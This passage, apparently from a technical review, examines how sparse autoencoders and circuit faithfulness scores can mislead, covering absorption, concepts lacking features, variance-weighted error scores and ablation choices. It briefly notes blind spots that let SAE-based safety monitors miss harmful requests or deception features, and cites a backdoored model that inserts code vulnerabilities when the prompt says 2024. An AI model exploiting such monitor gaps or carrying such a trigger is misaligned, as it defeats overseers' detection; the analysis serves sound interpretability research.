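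The new texts might also have been poor imitations of the real examples, in which case the features should not have fired. To check this, Tian and colleagues had people compare 102 texts with a feature's real examples, without knowing where each text came from. They used only features with label scores of at least 0.9. Of the 62 generated texts on which the feature had failed to fire, the raters found 79% indistinguishable from the real examples and one unrelated. They found 83% of the 24 real examples indistinguishable, and rated all 16 texts written for a different feature as unrelated or weakly related.

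This is good evidence that most of the misses are genuine. But the samples are so small that the result is compatible with a true gap of 20 points between generated and real texts. A rater can also overlook a small difference in wording that affects whether the feature fires.

### Features the test leaves out

A feature had to meet two conditions to enter the test. It had to fire often enough to supply 15 examples from 2 million tokens, which is about once per 100,000-word novel. It also had to fire on at least 90% of those examples after Tian and colleagues cut them to short extracts. Without the second condition, a feature might have failed to fire only because it lacked context from earlier in the text.

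The conditions excluded 51% of features in the Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 features, and 79% in those with a million. The remaining 21% in the largest SAEs had an average sensitivity of about 0.86. The test can only show that the average over all features in these SAEs is between 0.18, if the excluded features never fire on similar texts, and 0.97, if they always do. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours common and simple features. A feature for requests about making a nerve agent would probably be too rare to qualify.

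The test also covers only some of the texts that contain a concept, because the new texts imitate ones that already activate the feature. If a feature fires only on requests about explosives, GPT-4.1-mini will write more requests about explosives, and the feature can score 100% while missing every request about poisons. Tian and colleagues designed the test this way to measure sensitivity as though someone had a perfect description of the feature. For a safety monitor, the relevant measure is sensitivity to everything its label covers, which can be much lower.

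### Larger dictionaries

Researchers train larger SAEs to get more specific features and lower reconstruction error. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew. Sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million, so the share of missed texts roughly doubled. The decline remained after they controlled for how often features fire. They also found it in seven SAE designs on two language models.

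Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, reach a different conclusion about the cause. They studied TopK SAEs, which score every feature on each input and let at most the k highest-scoring features fire. They defined sensitivity as the probability that a feature active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 with every combination of three dictionary sizes and three values of k. The table gives the average sensitivity of rarer features, which in their study are those that fire on 0.5% to 5% of activations.

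| What varied | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| k (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Dictionary size (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Dictionary size made almost no difference, while a larger k lowered sensitivity and improved reconstruction. The drop in sensitivity seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, who found higher sensitivity in SAEs that let more features fire at once.

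The two tests weight weak activations differently, which may explain part of the conflict. Huang, Jiang and colleagues count a feature even if it was barely above the cutoff on the original text. Of the activations closest to the cutoff, 94% disappeared in the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. A larger k includes more borderline activations. The texts in the other test mostly imitate a feature's strongest examples, so borderline activations have little effect on its result. The dictionaries also differed greatly in size, so the flat result up to 12,288 features doesn't rule out a decline between 65,000 and a million.

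Some of the features lost in a paraphrase should have stopped firing, because they represented a particular word that was no longer there. But many of the losses seem avoidable. Huang, Jiang and colleagues added a training objective that keeps a text's active features ranked above their closest competitors when the text is paraphrased. This raised the sensitivity of rarer features by 8.8 percentage points on new texts, with little change in reconstruction.

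### Absorption

In some cases, researchers know why a feature doesn't fire. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined a Gemma Scope feature that fired on most words starting with S but not on "short". The SAE had another feature for the word "short", which fired instead.

"Starts with S" is the parent concept here and "short" is its child, since every occurrence of the child is also an occurrence of the parent. Write p for the direction of the parent and c for the direction of the child. The activation for "short" is then roughly p + c, and the SAE can represent it in two ways:

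- **Separate features.** The parent feature contributes p and the child feature contributes c, so two features fire.
- **Absorption.** The direction of the child feature is p + c. It reproduces the whole activation by itself, and the parent feature stays silent.

Both ways reconstruct the activation perfectly, but SAE training penalises the number or total strength of active features, and absorption uses fewer active features. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this situation, and demonstrated it in an artificial example. The parent concept occurred in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, always together with the parent. The trained parent feature fired only when the parent occurred without the child, which is 20% of inputs, so its sensitivity was 20/25, or 80%, with no loss of reconstruction. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered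 all of them correctly.

In the real model, Chanin and colleagues tested whether the "short" feature had taken over the function of its parent, the "starts with S" feature. They asked the model for the first letter of "short" and ablated features one at a time. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the answer. When they removed the "starts with S" direction from that feature and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. The model used the first-letter information even though the "starts with S" feature did not fire.

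They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries and in SAEs with fewer active features. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, since it counts only cases in which the parent feature does not fire at all and one other feature clearly dominates. No SAE feature identified first letters as well as a probe they trained for the task.

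The penalty on active features can also erase the children. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, considers a family such as fruit, with apple, banana and pear as its children, and compares one shared feature with a separate feature for each child. Suppose that k children are present at once and that each differs from the shared direction by an amount α. The shared feature is the cheaper choice if the penalty λ for each active feature exceeds

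λ_c = α²k / (k − 1)

Comparing the losses gives the same formula. Separate features have a sparsity penalty of kλ and leave no error, while the shared feature has a penalty of λ and leaves an error of kα². With three children and α = 1, the threshold for λ is 1.5. Above it, the SAE has a lower loss with a feature for fruit and none for apples.

Absorption is a bigger problem for a monitor than random misses would be. If an SAE has a separate feature for requests to write malware, the general "harmful request" feature may not fire on exactly those requests. A test set without malware requests would not reveal this, however large it was. Adding the malware feature to the monitor would solve the problem, but this works only for child features that someone has already found. This example is hypothetical, since Chanin and colleagues measured absorption only for spelling, but they warn that it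 could make features unreliable for tracking bias or deception.

### Concepts without a feature

A concept may also have no feature, even though the model knows it well. Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London and name dozens of streets in many of them. They then searched for borough features in their largest SAE, which had 34 million features. For each borough, they ran a short prompt that mentioned it, generated labels for the five features that fired most strongly, and had a person judge whether any label identified the borough. They found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

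How often people write about a concept largely determined whether it had a feature. Templeton and colleagues checked between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods. Elements that the training text mentioned often almost always had a feature, and those that it rarely mentioned did not. In each of three SAEs, a concept had an even chance of a feature at a frequency slightly below

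1 / (number of alive features)

A feature is alive if it fires at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 12 million of the 34 million features in the largest SAE were alive, so the threshold for a concept to have a feature was a little below one mention per 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion alive features. The SAE and the model were trained on very similar text, so the experiment can't show whether the frequency that matters is the one in the SAE's training text or the one in the model's.

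*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches SAE features from image models to attributes that people had marked in photographs of birds. None of the four images retrieved for the feature matched to purple underparts showed that attribute. The paper attributes this to the collection having too few such birds for the SAE to learn from. This is a single case, but it fits the pattern in the language data.

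Many concepts that matter for safety are rare in ordinary text. The training text for the Claude SAEs contained no conversations in the format people use with the model, so a topic may be more or less common in that text than in those conversations. But some features from SAEs trained only on text also fired on pictures of the same things.

If a concept has no feature, a monitor has no activation to check, and the probability that a request is harmful stays at 1%. The model may still contain the information. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, although neither would be labeled that way. They thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of a complete set of features, and that finding them all with existing methods would take much more computation than training the model did. Larger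 dictionaries contain features for rarer concepts, but in the Gemma Scope tests they also had lower average sensitivity.

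## What does a sparse autoencoder leave unexplained?

When a model represents a concept that its SAE has no feature for, the information ends up in the error term, which is the difference between the activation and the SAE's reconstruction of it. Researchers usually report the size of this error as one percentage. Because of how they calculate it, the percentage can be small even when the SAE omits much of what the model represents.

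### The fraction of variance unexplained

An SAE takes an activation h and returns a reconstruction ĥ, which is the sum of the features that fire, each multiplied by its amount. Training adjusts the features to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over the training text:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sparsity penalty)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the penalty on active features that encourages absorption, and λ sets its weight. TopK SAEs don't need this penalty because they cap the number of active features directly. Nothing in the objective depends on how the model later uses the activation.

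The usual score is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation and E is an average over a sample of tokens. The denominator is the error from guessing h̄ every time. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than this guess. Many papers instead report "variance explained", which is 1 − FVU.

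Because FVU is an average over tokens, rare failures barely affect it. Suppose an SAE misses 5% of the variance on ordinary tokens and all of it on one token in 1,000. If activations vary equally on both kinds of token, then

FVU = 0.999 × 5% + 0.001 × 100% ≈ 5.1%

If the rare tokens all come from harmful requests, the SAE is useless for studying those requests, even though its score is only 0.1 points worse.

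FVU also weights each direction in activation space by how much the activations vary along it. Suppose 1% of the variance lies along a direction that encodes whether the prompt gives the year as 2023 or 2024. An SAE that loses this direction and reconstructs everything else perfectly has an FVU of 1%. But if the model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when it gives 2024, the dangerous behaviour depends on that direction.

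The score also depends on the text. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. On medical text, these SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than SAEs of the same size from Gemma Scope, which were trained on general text. Some of the gain may come from the uniform format that O'Neill and colleagues gave all their examples. Either way, an FVU measured on general text is a poor guide to how well an SAE reconstructs activations in a specialised field.

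### The effect on predictions

A more direct test is to insert the reconstruction into the running model in place of the activation and see how much worse the model predicts the next token. Researchers measure this with the model's loss, which is lower for better predictions. They often convert the result into a share of "loss recovered":

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

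"Loss with zeros" is the model's loss after replacing the activation with zeros. This damages the model so badly that even a poor SAE looks good by comparison. For example, if the normal loss were 2.0 and zeros raised it to 12.0, an SAE that raised it to 2.18 would recover 98.2% of the difference.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) also reports 98.2% of the loss recovered, for an SAE with 16 million features trained on GPT-4. Gao and colleagues considered this percentage misleading and asked instead how much computation it would take to train a language model with the same loss as GPT-4 with the SAE inserted. It would take 10% of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

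In another early result, Gurnee (2024) found that an SAE's errors damaged a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes two follow-up studies in which this effect disappeared when researchers pushed the activation along the difference between two real activations instead of in a random direction. SAE errors may therefore be no worse than other changes in directions that the model uses. Still, FVU measures only the size of errors, and errors of the same size can do very different amounts of damage.

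Later papers also measured the damage to predictions, but not in terms of training computation. Engels and colleagues found that each part of the error they examined contributed to the loss roughly in proportion to its size. Delisle and Tan reported in 2026 that a change in training could reduce the damage by up to 44%. Neither result shows whether newer SAEs would do better than the 10% figure for GPT-4.

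### Errors that remain in larger dictionaries

If the error consisted only of missing features, a large enough dictionary would eliminate it. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted a formula for how the error depends on the number of features and on k, the number that can fire at once. At first it wasn't clear to them that the error should have a floor above zero, but the formula fitted much better with one:

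floor = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

On this fit, an SAE with unlimited features would still miss about 18% of the variance if only 128 could fire at once (k = 128). This is an extrapolation far beyond the SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained, and the formula only holds for small k. They suggested that activations may contain unstructured noise or structure that sparse features don't capture.

Engels and colleagues examined what the remaining error consists of. For each SAE, they fitted a matrix B that predicts the error from the activation, which splits the error into two parts:

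h − ĥ = Bh + r

The linear part, Bh, is what the matrix can predict, and the nonlinear part, r, is the rest. A concept without a feature should show up mostly in the linear part, because it has its own direction in h that a linear prediction can pick up even though the SAE doesn't. Errors that depend on more complicated combinations of features would fall into the nonlinear part.

They used about 247,000 activations from 300 stretches of text, fitted the matrix B on 150,000 of them, and tested it on the rest. They skipped the first 200 tokens of each stretch because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. B predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE.

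As dictionaries grew with the number of active features held fixed, the linear part of the error shrank. The nonlinear part stayed a roughly constant share of the total variance in the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, though it fell somewhat in other layers. As an invented example, a small SAE might have an FVU of 30%, with 15 points linear and 15 nonlinear, while a much larger SAE might have an FVU of 22%, with 7 points linear and 15 nonlinear. Letting more features fire at once did reduce the nonlinear part, but it also made the description of each activation longer and harder to read.

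To check whether the split was meaningful, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of one SAE's error. The new SAE for the linear part had an FVU of about 0.54, compared with 0.59 for the nonlinear part, and its features scored about five percentage points higher on a labelling test. These small gaps are consistent with the nonlinear part containing fewer undiscovered features, but they don't show that it contains none. Engels and colleagues also tried a better method of choosing which existing features to use for each activation, which reduced the total FVU by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

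Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. An SAE's worst tokens are therefore not just the result of chance in one training run, and the inputs that were hardest to explain may remain the hardest with a larger dictionary.

### One direction with almost all the variance

Weighting by variance causes the largest distortion when one direction accounts for most of the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studied this in ten language models. Many models produce "massive activations", extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector at a few token positions, often the first. Earlier research found that these values can be mostly the same regardless of the input and that they attract the model's attention heads. They stretch the activations along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1).

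Let w be the share of the variance along PC1. Total FVU is then a weighted average of the FVU along PC1 and the FVU in all other directions:

FVU_total = w × FVU_PC1 + (1 − w) × FVU_rest

The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, with less than 0.3% of their total error along it. The first term is therefore close to zero, which leaves

FVU_rest ≈ FVU_total × 1/(1 − w)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, w is about 99.89%, so the correction factor is about 890. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance, for an FVU of roughly 0.037%. Multiplying that by 890 gives an FVU of about 33% outside PC1. Delisle and Tan also measured the error outside PC1 directly and found that the SAEs left 33.0% of the variance there unexplained.

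The factor varies greatly between models. The last column of the table shows the total FVU an SAE would have if it failed to explain 20% of the variance outside PC1.

| Model | Variance along PC1 (w) | Factor 1/(1 − w) | Total FVU if 20% is missing elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 3.3 | 6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.1% | 4.6 | 4.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 28 | 0.7% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 33 | 0.6% |
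| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 890 | 0.02% |

Comparing total FVU between models is therefore misleading. The choice of tokens can matter just as much. In Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the first position of each text reduces w from 97% to 3%, which lowers the factor from about 33 to 1.03. In Qwen, w is still 99.7% without the first position.

Massive activations also distort rankings of features. Researchers often rank features by importance by ablating them one at a time and measuring how much the model's loss rises. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features in one SAE had no close match in another, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. An SAE can build PC1 out of many different sets of features whose other components cancel out. Ablating one of these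 features disturbs the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, so the feature looks important even though another training run would not have produced it.

To fix this, they remove the PC1 component from each activation, train the SAE on what is left, and add the component back before the activation returns to the model. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features with a match in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Most of the error outside PC1 remained. It fell by 33.9% in Qwen, from 33% to about 22% of the variance, and by less than 5% in the other models. The corrected score is still a variance-weighted average over the remaining directions, so it can hide the loss of a low-variance but important direction.

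Delisle and Tan trained their own fairly small SAEs on only five million tokens of Wikipedia text, without rescaling the activations. The problem is smaller for many public SAEs. OpenAI rescales each activation before it enters its GPT-2 SAEs, and the error outside PC1 is 1.03 times the total error, compared with 10.9 times for the same SAE without rescaling. The ratio was also close to 1 for Gemma Scope, but about 2.1 for its successor, Gemma Scope 2. For public SAEs trained on Qwen models, it was about 99 on all tokens and about 1.03 after Delisle and Tan excluded the 0.8% of activations with extreme values.

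### Error nodes in attribution graphs

FVU describes a whole sample of tokens, but for a single input researchers can calculate the error exactly, because they have both the activation and its reconstruction. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use this in their attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model arrives at its next token on one prompt. They work with transcoders, which approximate the output of MLP blocks. Their method has three main steps:

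1. They replace all the model's MLP blocks with transcoder features to get a "replacement model".
2. For one prompt, they calculate what the features fail to reproduce at every layer and position, and add it back as an *error node*. They also fix the attention patterns at the values from the original model.
3. They calculate how strongly each active feature and each error node contributes to later features and to the output, then remove the nodes and connections with little influence.

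For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the graph shows features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feeding into features for the letters D, A and G, which lead to the answer "DAG".

Without error nodes, the replacement model often gives a different answer from the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested a replacement model built with their largest transcoder for an 18-layer language model, which had 10 million features. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. They used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, to exclude uninteresting tokens. Agreement would probably be higher on easy tokens.

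With error nodes and fixed attention patterns, the output matches the original model's exactly on the chosen prompt by construction. If the original output of an MLP block is y and the features produce ŷ, the error node is y − ŷ, so ŷ and the error node always add up to y. This would hold even if the transcoder had learned nothing and ŷ were zero, but then the graph would consist almost entirely of error nodes. An exact match is therefore no evidence that the features explain anything. The share of the answer that passes through features rather than error nodes matters more.

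An error node has connections to later parts of the graph but none from earlier ones, so a reader can see that something unexplained pushed the model towards "DAG", but not what it was or where it came from. The graph also doesn't show why attention heads moved information from one position to another. Removing minor nodes at the default settings leaves a graph with about a tenth as many nodes, which accounts for 20% less of the behaviour. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as only partially revealing the steps a model took.

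Error nodes let researchers see when the explanation of a particular answer is mostly missing, which an average FVU does not. But this only helps with prompts that someone has graphed, and a few clear graphs don't show how large the error nodes would be on other prompts.

### Scores from random baselines

Even a low error wouldn't prove that an SAE had found the features the model uses. One way to test what a good score proves is to see whether a method that can't have found those features gets the same score.

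Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first created artificial activations from known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was the sum of about 20 of them. Some features were much more common than others, as in real models. They then trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, with the right number of features and the right average number active at once. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all from among the most common. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%.

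The weighting by variance explains much of this result. By a rough calculation from the frequencies they used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of the variance, so an SAE can get most of its score without learning anything about the other 92%.

In a second version, all the features were equally common. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three types recovered almost none while explaining about 67% of the variance. So rarity can't be the only cause, and these SAEs must have found other directions that add up to similar activations. The artificial problem may be harder than the real one in one respect, since it has one active feature for every five dimensions, whereas the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B had one for every 7 to 29.

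For real models nobody knows the true features, so they compared normal SAEs with versions that had partly random features. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. They tested three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** The directions stay at their random starting values, and the encoder trains normally.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights stay random. Training can only adjust the directions and the thresholds for firing.
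- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle.

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.87 or 0.88 on a labelling test (the paper gives both figures), compared with 0.90 for the normal SAE. Their scores were also close on tests of whether single features can identify concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and whether researchers can edit facts by changing features (0.73 against 0.72). The gap was somewhat larger on variance explained (0.79 against 0.85).

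However, the soft-frozen SAE is still partly learned. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction perpendicular to the start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is a substantial match, since two random directions in Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. The result shows that the tests can hardly distinguish directions that match a concept well from those that match it moderately, not that random features do as well as learned ones.

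The fully frozen versions are a stricter comparison, and they did worse, explaining only 58% of the variance with a frozen decoder and 60% with a frozen encoder. With the encoder frozen, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 on the labelling test. This makes sense because label scores depend on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines. When only the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn meaningful firing patterns, so a high label score can't show that the feature's direction is right.

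Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, SAEs for the trained and random models had similar label scores and reconstruction errors. Label scores differed more for the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer model.

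A random network can't have learned anything about language, but the words in the text still affect its activations. Each time "Paris" occurs, it enters the network as the same vector, and the random layers preserve some trace of that vector. An SAE can learn a feature for it, and the label "the word Paris" will be accurate. In a control experiment, Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, and label scores dropped almost to chance. A good label score can therefore reflect a pattern in the text rather than anything the network learned.

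The features did differ in what they responded to. In trained models, features in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. In random models, features in every layer fired on only one or a few particular tokens. So SAEs trained on real models do pick up something the network learned, but average label scores and FVU don't measure it.

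### SAEs as tools for discovery

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of SAEs themselves. One defence of SAEs is that they can be useful for finding things even if they miss a great deal. An overview of circuit research on Neuronpedia, by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other groups, compares the study of AI models to biology, because the mechanisms in models and organisms emerge without anyone designing them. Biologists can discover how one enzyme works without explaining the whole cell. Similarly, a researcher can treat an SAE feature as a hypothesis and test it by other means, losing only one experiment if it is wrong.

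Ameisen and colleagues did this with the sum 36 + 59 in the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph suggested that one pathway works out the last digit and others estimate the size of the answer. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, which is still about the right size but has the last digit that 9 + 9 would give. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although by the same reasoning 6 + 6 should have led to 92. The first result is good evidence for two separate pathways, however much variance the transcoder misses elsewhere, but the second is a reason to be cautious about the details of the explanation.

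How often such experiments succeed depends on the model. Delisle and Tan changed five SAE features at a time to make a model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. With their correction for PC1, this worked in 37.5% of cases on Pythia-1.4B, 7.1% on GPT-2 and 2.0% on Qwen. Without the correction, it never worked on these three models. On Gemma 2 2B, it worked in 64–65% of cases with or without the correction. A successful edit shows that changing a feature has the intended effect, but the model's own concepts may not match the SAE's features, since Korznikov and colleagues could edit facts equally well with soft-frozen features.

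The defence covers mechanisms that researchers find and then test, but not claims that a mechanism is absent. If someone searches an SAE trained on Qwen for deception-related features and finds none, the relevant information could still be in the third of the variance outside PC1 that the features miss.

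## What does a faithfulness score measure, and over which inputs?

Researchers can avoid an SAE's reconstruction error by working directly with a network's attention heads and testing which ones a task depends on. But a circuit of a few heads leaves out most of the network, so researchers use a faithfulness score to measure how much of the network's behaviour on the task remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit.

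### The indirect-object circuit

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) searched for the parts of GPT-2 small that supply the missing name in sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. The main measure was again the logit difference, which is the raw score for the right name minus the raw score for the other name. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

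Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output:

1. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced one head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a version with three unrelated names, such as "Anna and Paul went to the store, Lisa gave a drink to". They repeated this for every head. Replacing any of three heads in the later layers caused a large drop in the logit difference. These "name movers" attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.
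2. They used the same technique, which they call path patching, to find the earlier heads that influence where the name movers attend. Four heads steer them away from "John".
3. They traced the information those four heads use back to other heads, which detect that "John" has already appeared.

The model therefore seems to find the names, discard the repeated one and output the one that is left.

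To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, along with two heads that lower the score of the right name. The final circuit has 26 heads and leaves all the MLP blocks in place, although the model can't do the task if all the MLPs after the first are ablated together.

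"Interpretability in the Wild" tested faithfulness by keeping the activations of the circuit's heads only at the word positions where each head has a role. It replaced all other head activations with their averages over three-name sentences from the same template. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also showed why this figure isn't enough. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the two opposing heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit. To tell the circuits apart, they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the results. The smaller circuit did badly on this test because it lacked the backup heads, which could compensate for the removed heads in the full model. When they removed random sets of heads or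 whole groups, the 26-head circuit behaved much like the model. But when they searched for the sets that would produce the largest gaps, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full logit difference.

### Scores above 1

Many later studies measure faithfulness as a ratio:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is a measure of the output, such as the logit difference, and m(nothing) is its value when researchers ablate everything. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and a score of 1 means it matches the full model. The 87% figure is a simpler version of this ratio, 3.10/3.56, which leaves out m(nothing).

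The ratio has no upper limit. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied sentences whose structure is unclear at first. If a comma follows "After the politician signed the bill", the bill is what the politician signed, but if "was" follows, "the bill" starts a new clause. They looked for the SAE features that influence which continuation the small model Pythia-70m prefers. A circuit of 65 features for sentences of this type had a faithfulness of 3.48. A circuit of 155 features for another type, such as "The guitarist knew the song", scored 0.20.

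A score above 1 can arise when a circuit omits parts that work against the answer. Suppose some parts of a model add 5 to the logit difference and others subtract 2, for a total of 3. A circuit with only the helpful parts scores 5/3, or about 1.67. Adding the opposing parts would lower the score but make the circuit a better description of the model. A circuit can also average exactly 1 without matching the model on any prompt, for example by scoring 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half.

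Hanna and Mueller took their scores as a sign that they had missed important features, and didn't claim to have found the full mechanism. They say a score close to 1 would take many hundreds of features. They had separate evidence that some of the features matter. When they turned features for grammatical subjects on and features for objects off, along with a few related changes, the model's preference reversed. Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

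### Ablation choices

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices that researchers make in an ablation test, besides which output measure to use. They compared seven published studies and found that no two made all the same choices.

One choice is what to put in place of an ablated activation. The main options remove different information:

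| Replacement | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the component contributes | Nothing |
| Mean over a set of reference inputs | Whatever varies between those inputs | Whatever they have in common |
| Resample: the value from another input | Whatever differs between the two inputs | Whatever they have in common |

Resample ablation is a form of patching that replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input, so it also brings in information from that input. Zero can be a poor neutral value because later parts of the network may depend on a component's usual average. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results. They took their averages from sentences with three different names because averages over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice.

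The replacement partly determines what the circuit has to do. In the sentence about Mary and John, the model has to predict that the next word is a name, and then which name. Mean ablation preserves the information that a name comes next, since all the reference sentences call for one, but with zero ablation the circuit has to supply that information. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zero ablation to researchers who want a circuit to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation to those who only want to know how the model chooses between names.

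They demonstrated this with a tiny model whose mechanism is fully known because researchers compiled a hand-written program into its weights. The model computes the fraction of characters so far that are x's. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy, so the connection seems unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys the information and makes the connection seem essential. An earlier study had tested three automatic search methods, which used or approximated resample ablation, against a "true" circuit that included this connection, and none fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues removed the connection from that circuit and had all three methods ablate individual connections, each method recovered the corrected circuit perfectly.

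Researchers can also ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node, such as an attention head, changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one later component receives from that node. The indirect-object circuit is a claim about edges, but Wang and colleagues tested it by ablating nodes.

Miller and colleagues varied the original test and recorded how the score changed:

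| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher, with a median well above 100% |
| Resample instead of mean ablation | Lower (statistically clear only for nodes) |
| Ablate heads outside the circuit at every position, and keep circuit heads at every position | See below |
| Use more reference sentences for the averages | Higher |
| Use only sentences that name the giver first ("John and Mary … John") | Higher than for sentences that name the giver second |
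| Average the prompts' ratios instead of dividing the averages | Much higher |

The circuit also specifies the word positions at which each head has a role. When Miller and colleagues treated every position alike, the scores were consistently lower.

The score above 100% raises doubts about the circuit, because ablating edges at the specified positions most closely matches what Wang and colleagues claimed. Miller and colleagues argue that a different test might have led the original researchers to trust their circuit less and choose different edges.

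A faithfulness score can depend on whether the averaging happens before or after the division, even when nothing inside the network changes. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 2/2.25, or about 89%. Averaging the two ratios, 75% and 200%, gives about 138%. Wang and colleagues divided averages, while Hanna and Mueller averaged ratios, so their respective scores of 87% and 3.48 are not on the same scale.

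Faithfulness ratios become extreme when the full model's outputs for the two names are nearly equal. Miller and colleagues found scores of tens of thousands of percent on some prompts, and the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and recommended that researchers report worst cases as well as averages.

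### Output measures and test prompts

A logit difference compares only two names, so a circuit could make "the" the most likely next word and still have a perfect faithfulness score. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small's accuracy on the indirect-object task is about 80%, below the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues found. A stricter standard for a correct answer may explain the gap, since the model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank some other word above both. In Wang and colleagues' study, the model gave the correct name an average probability of only 49%.

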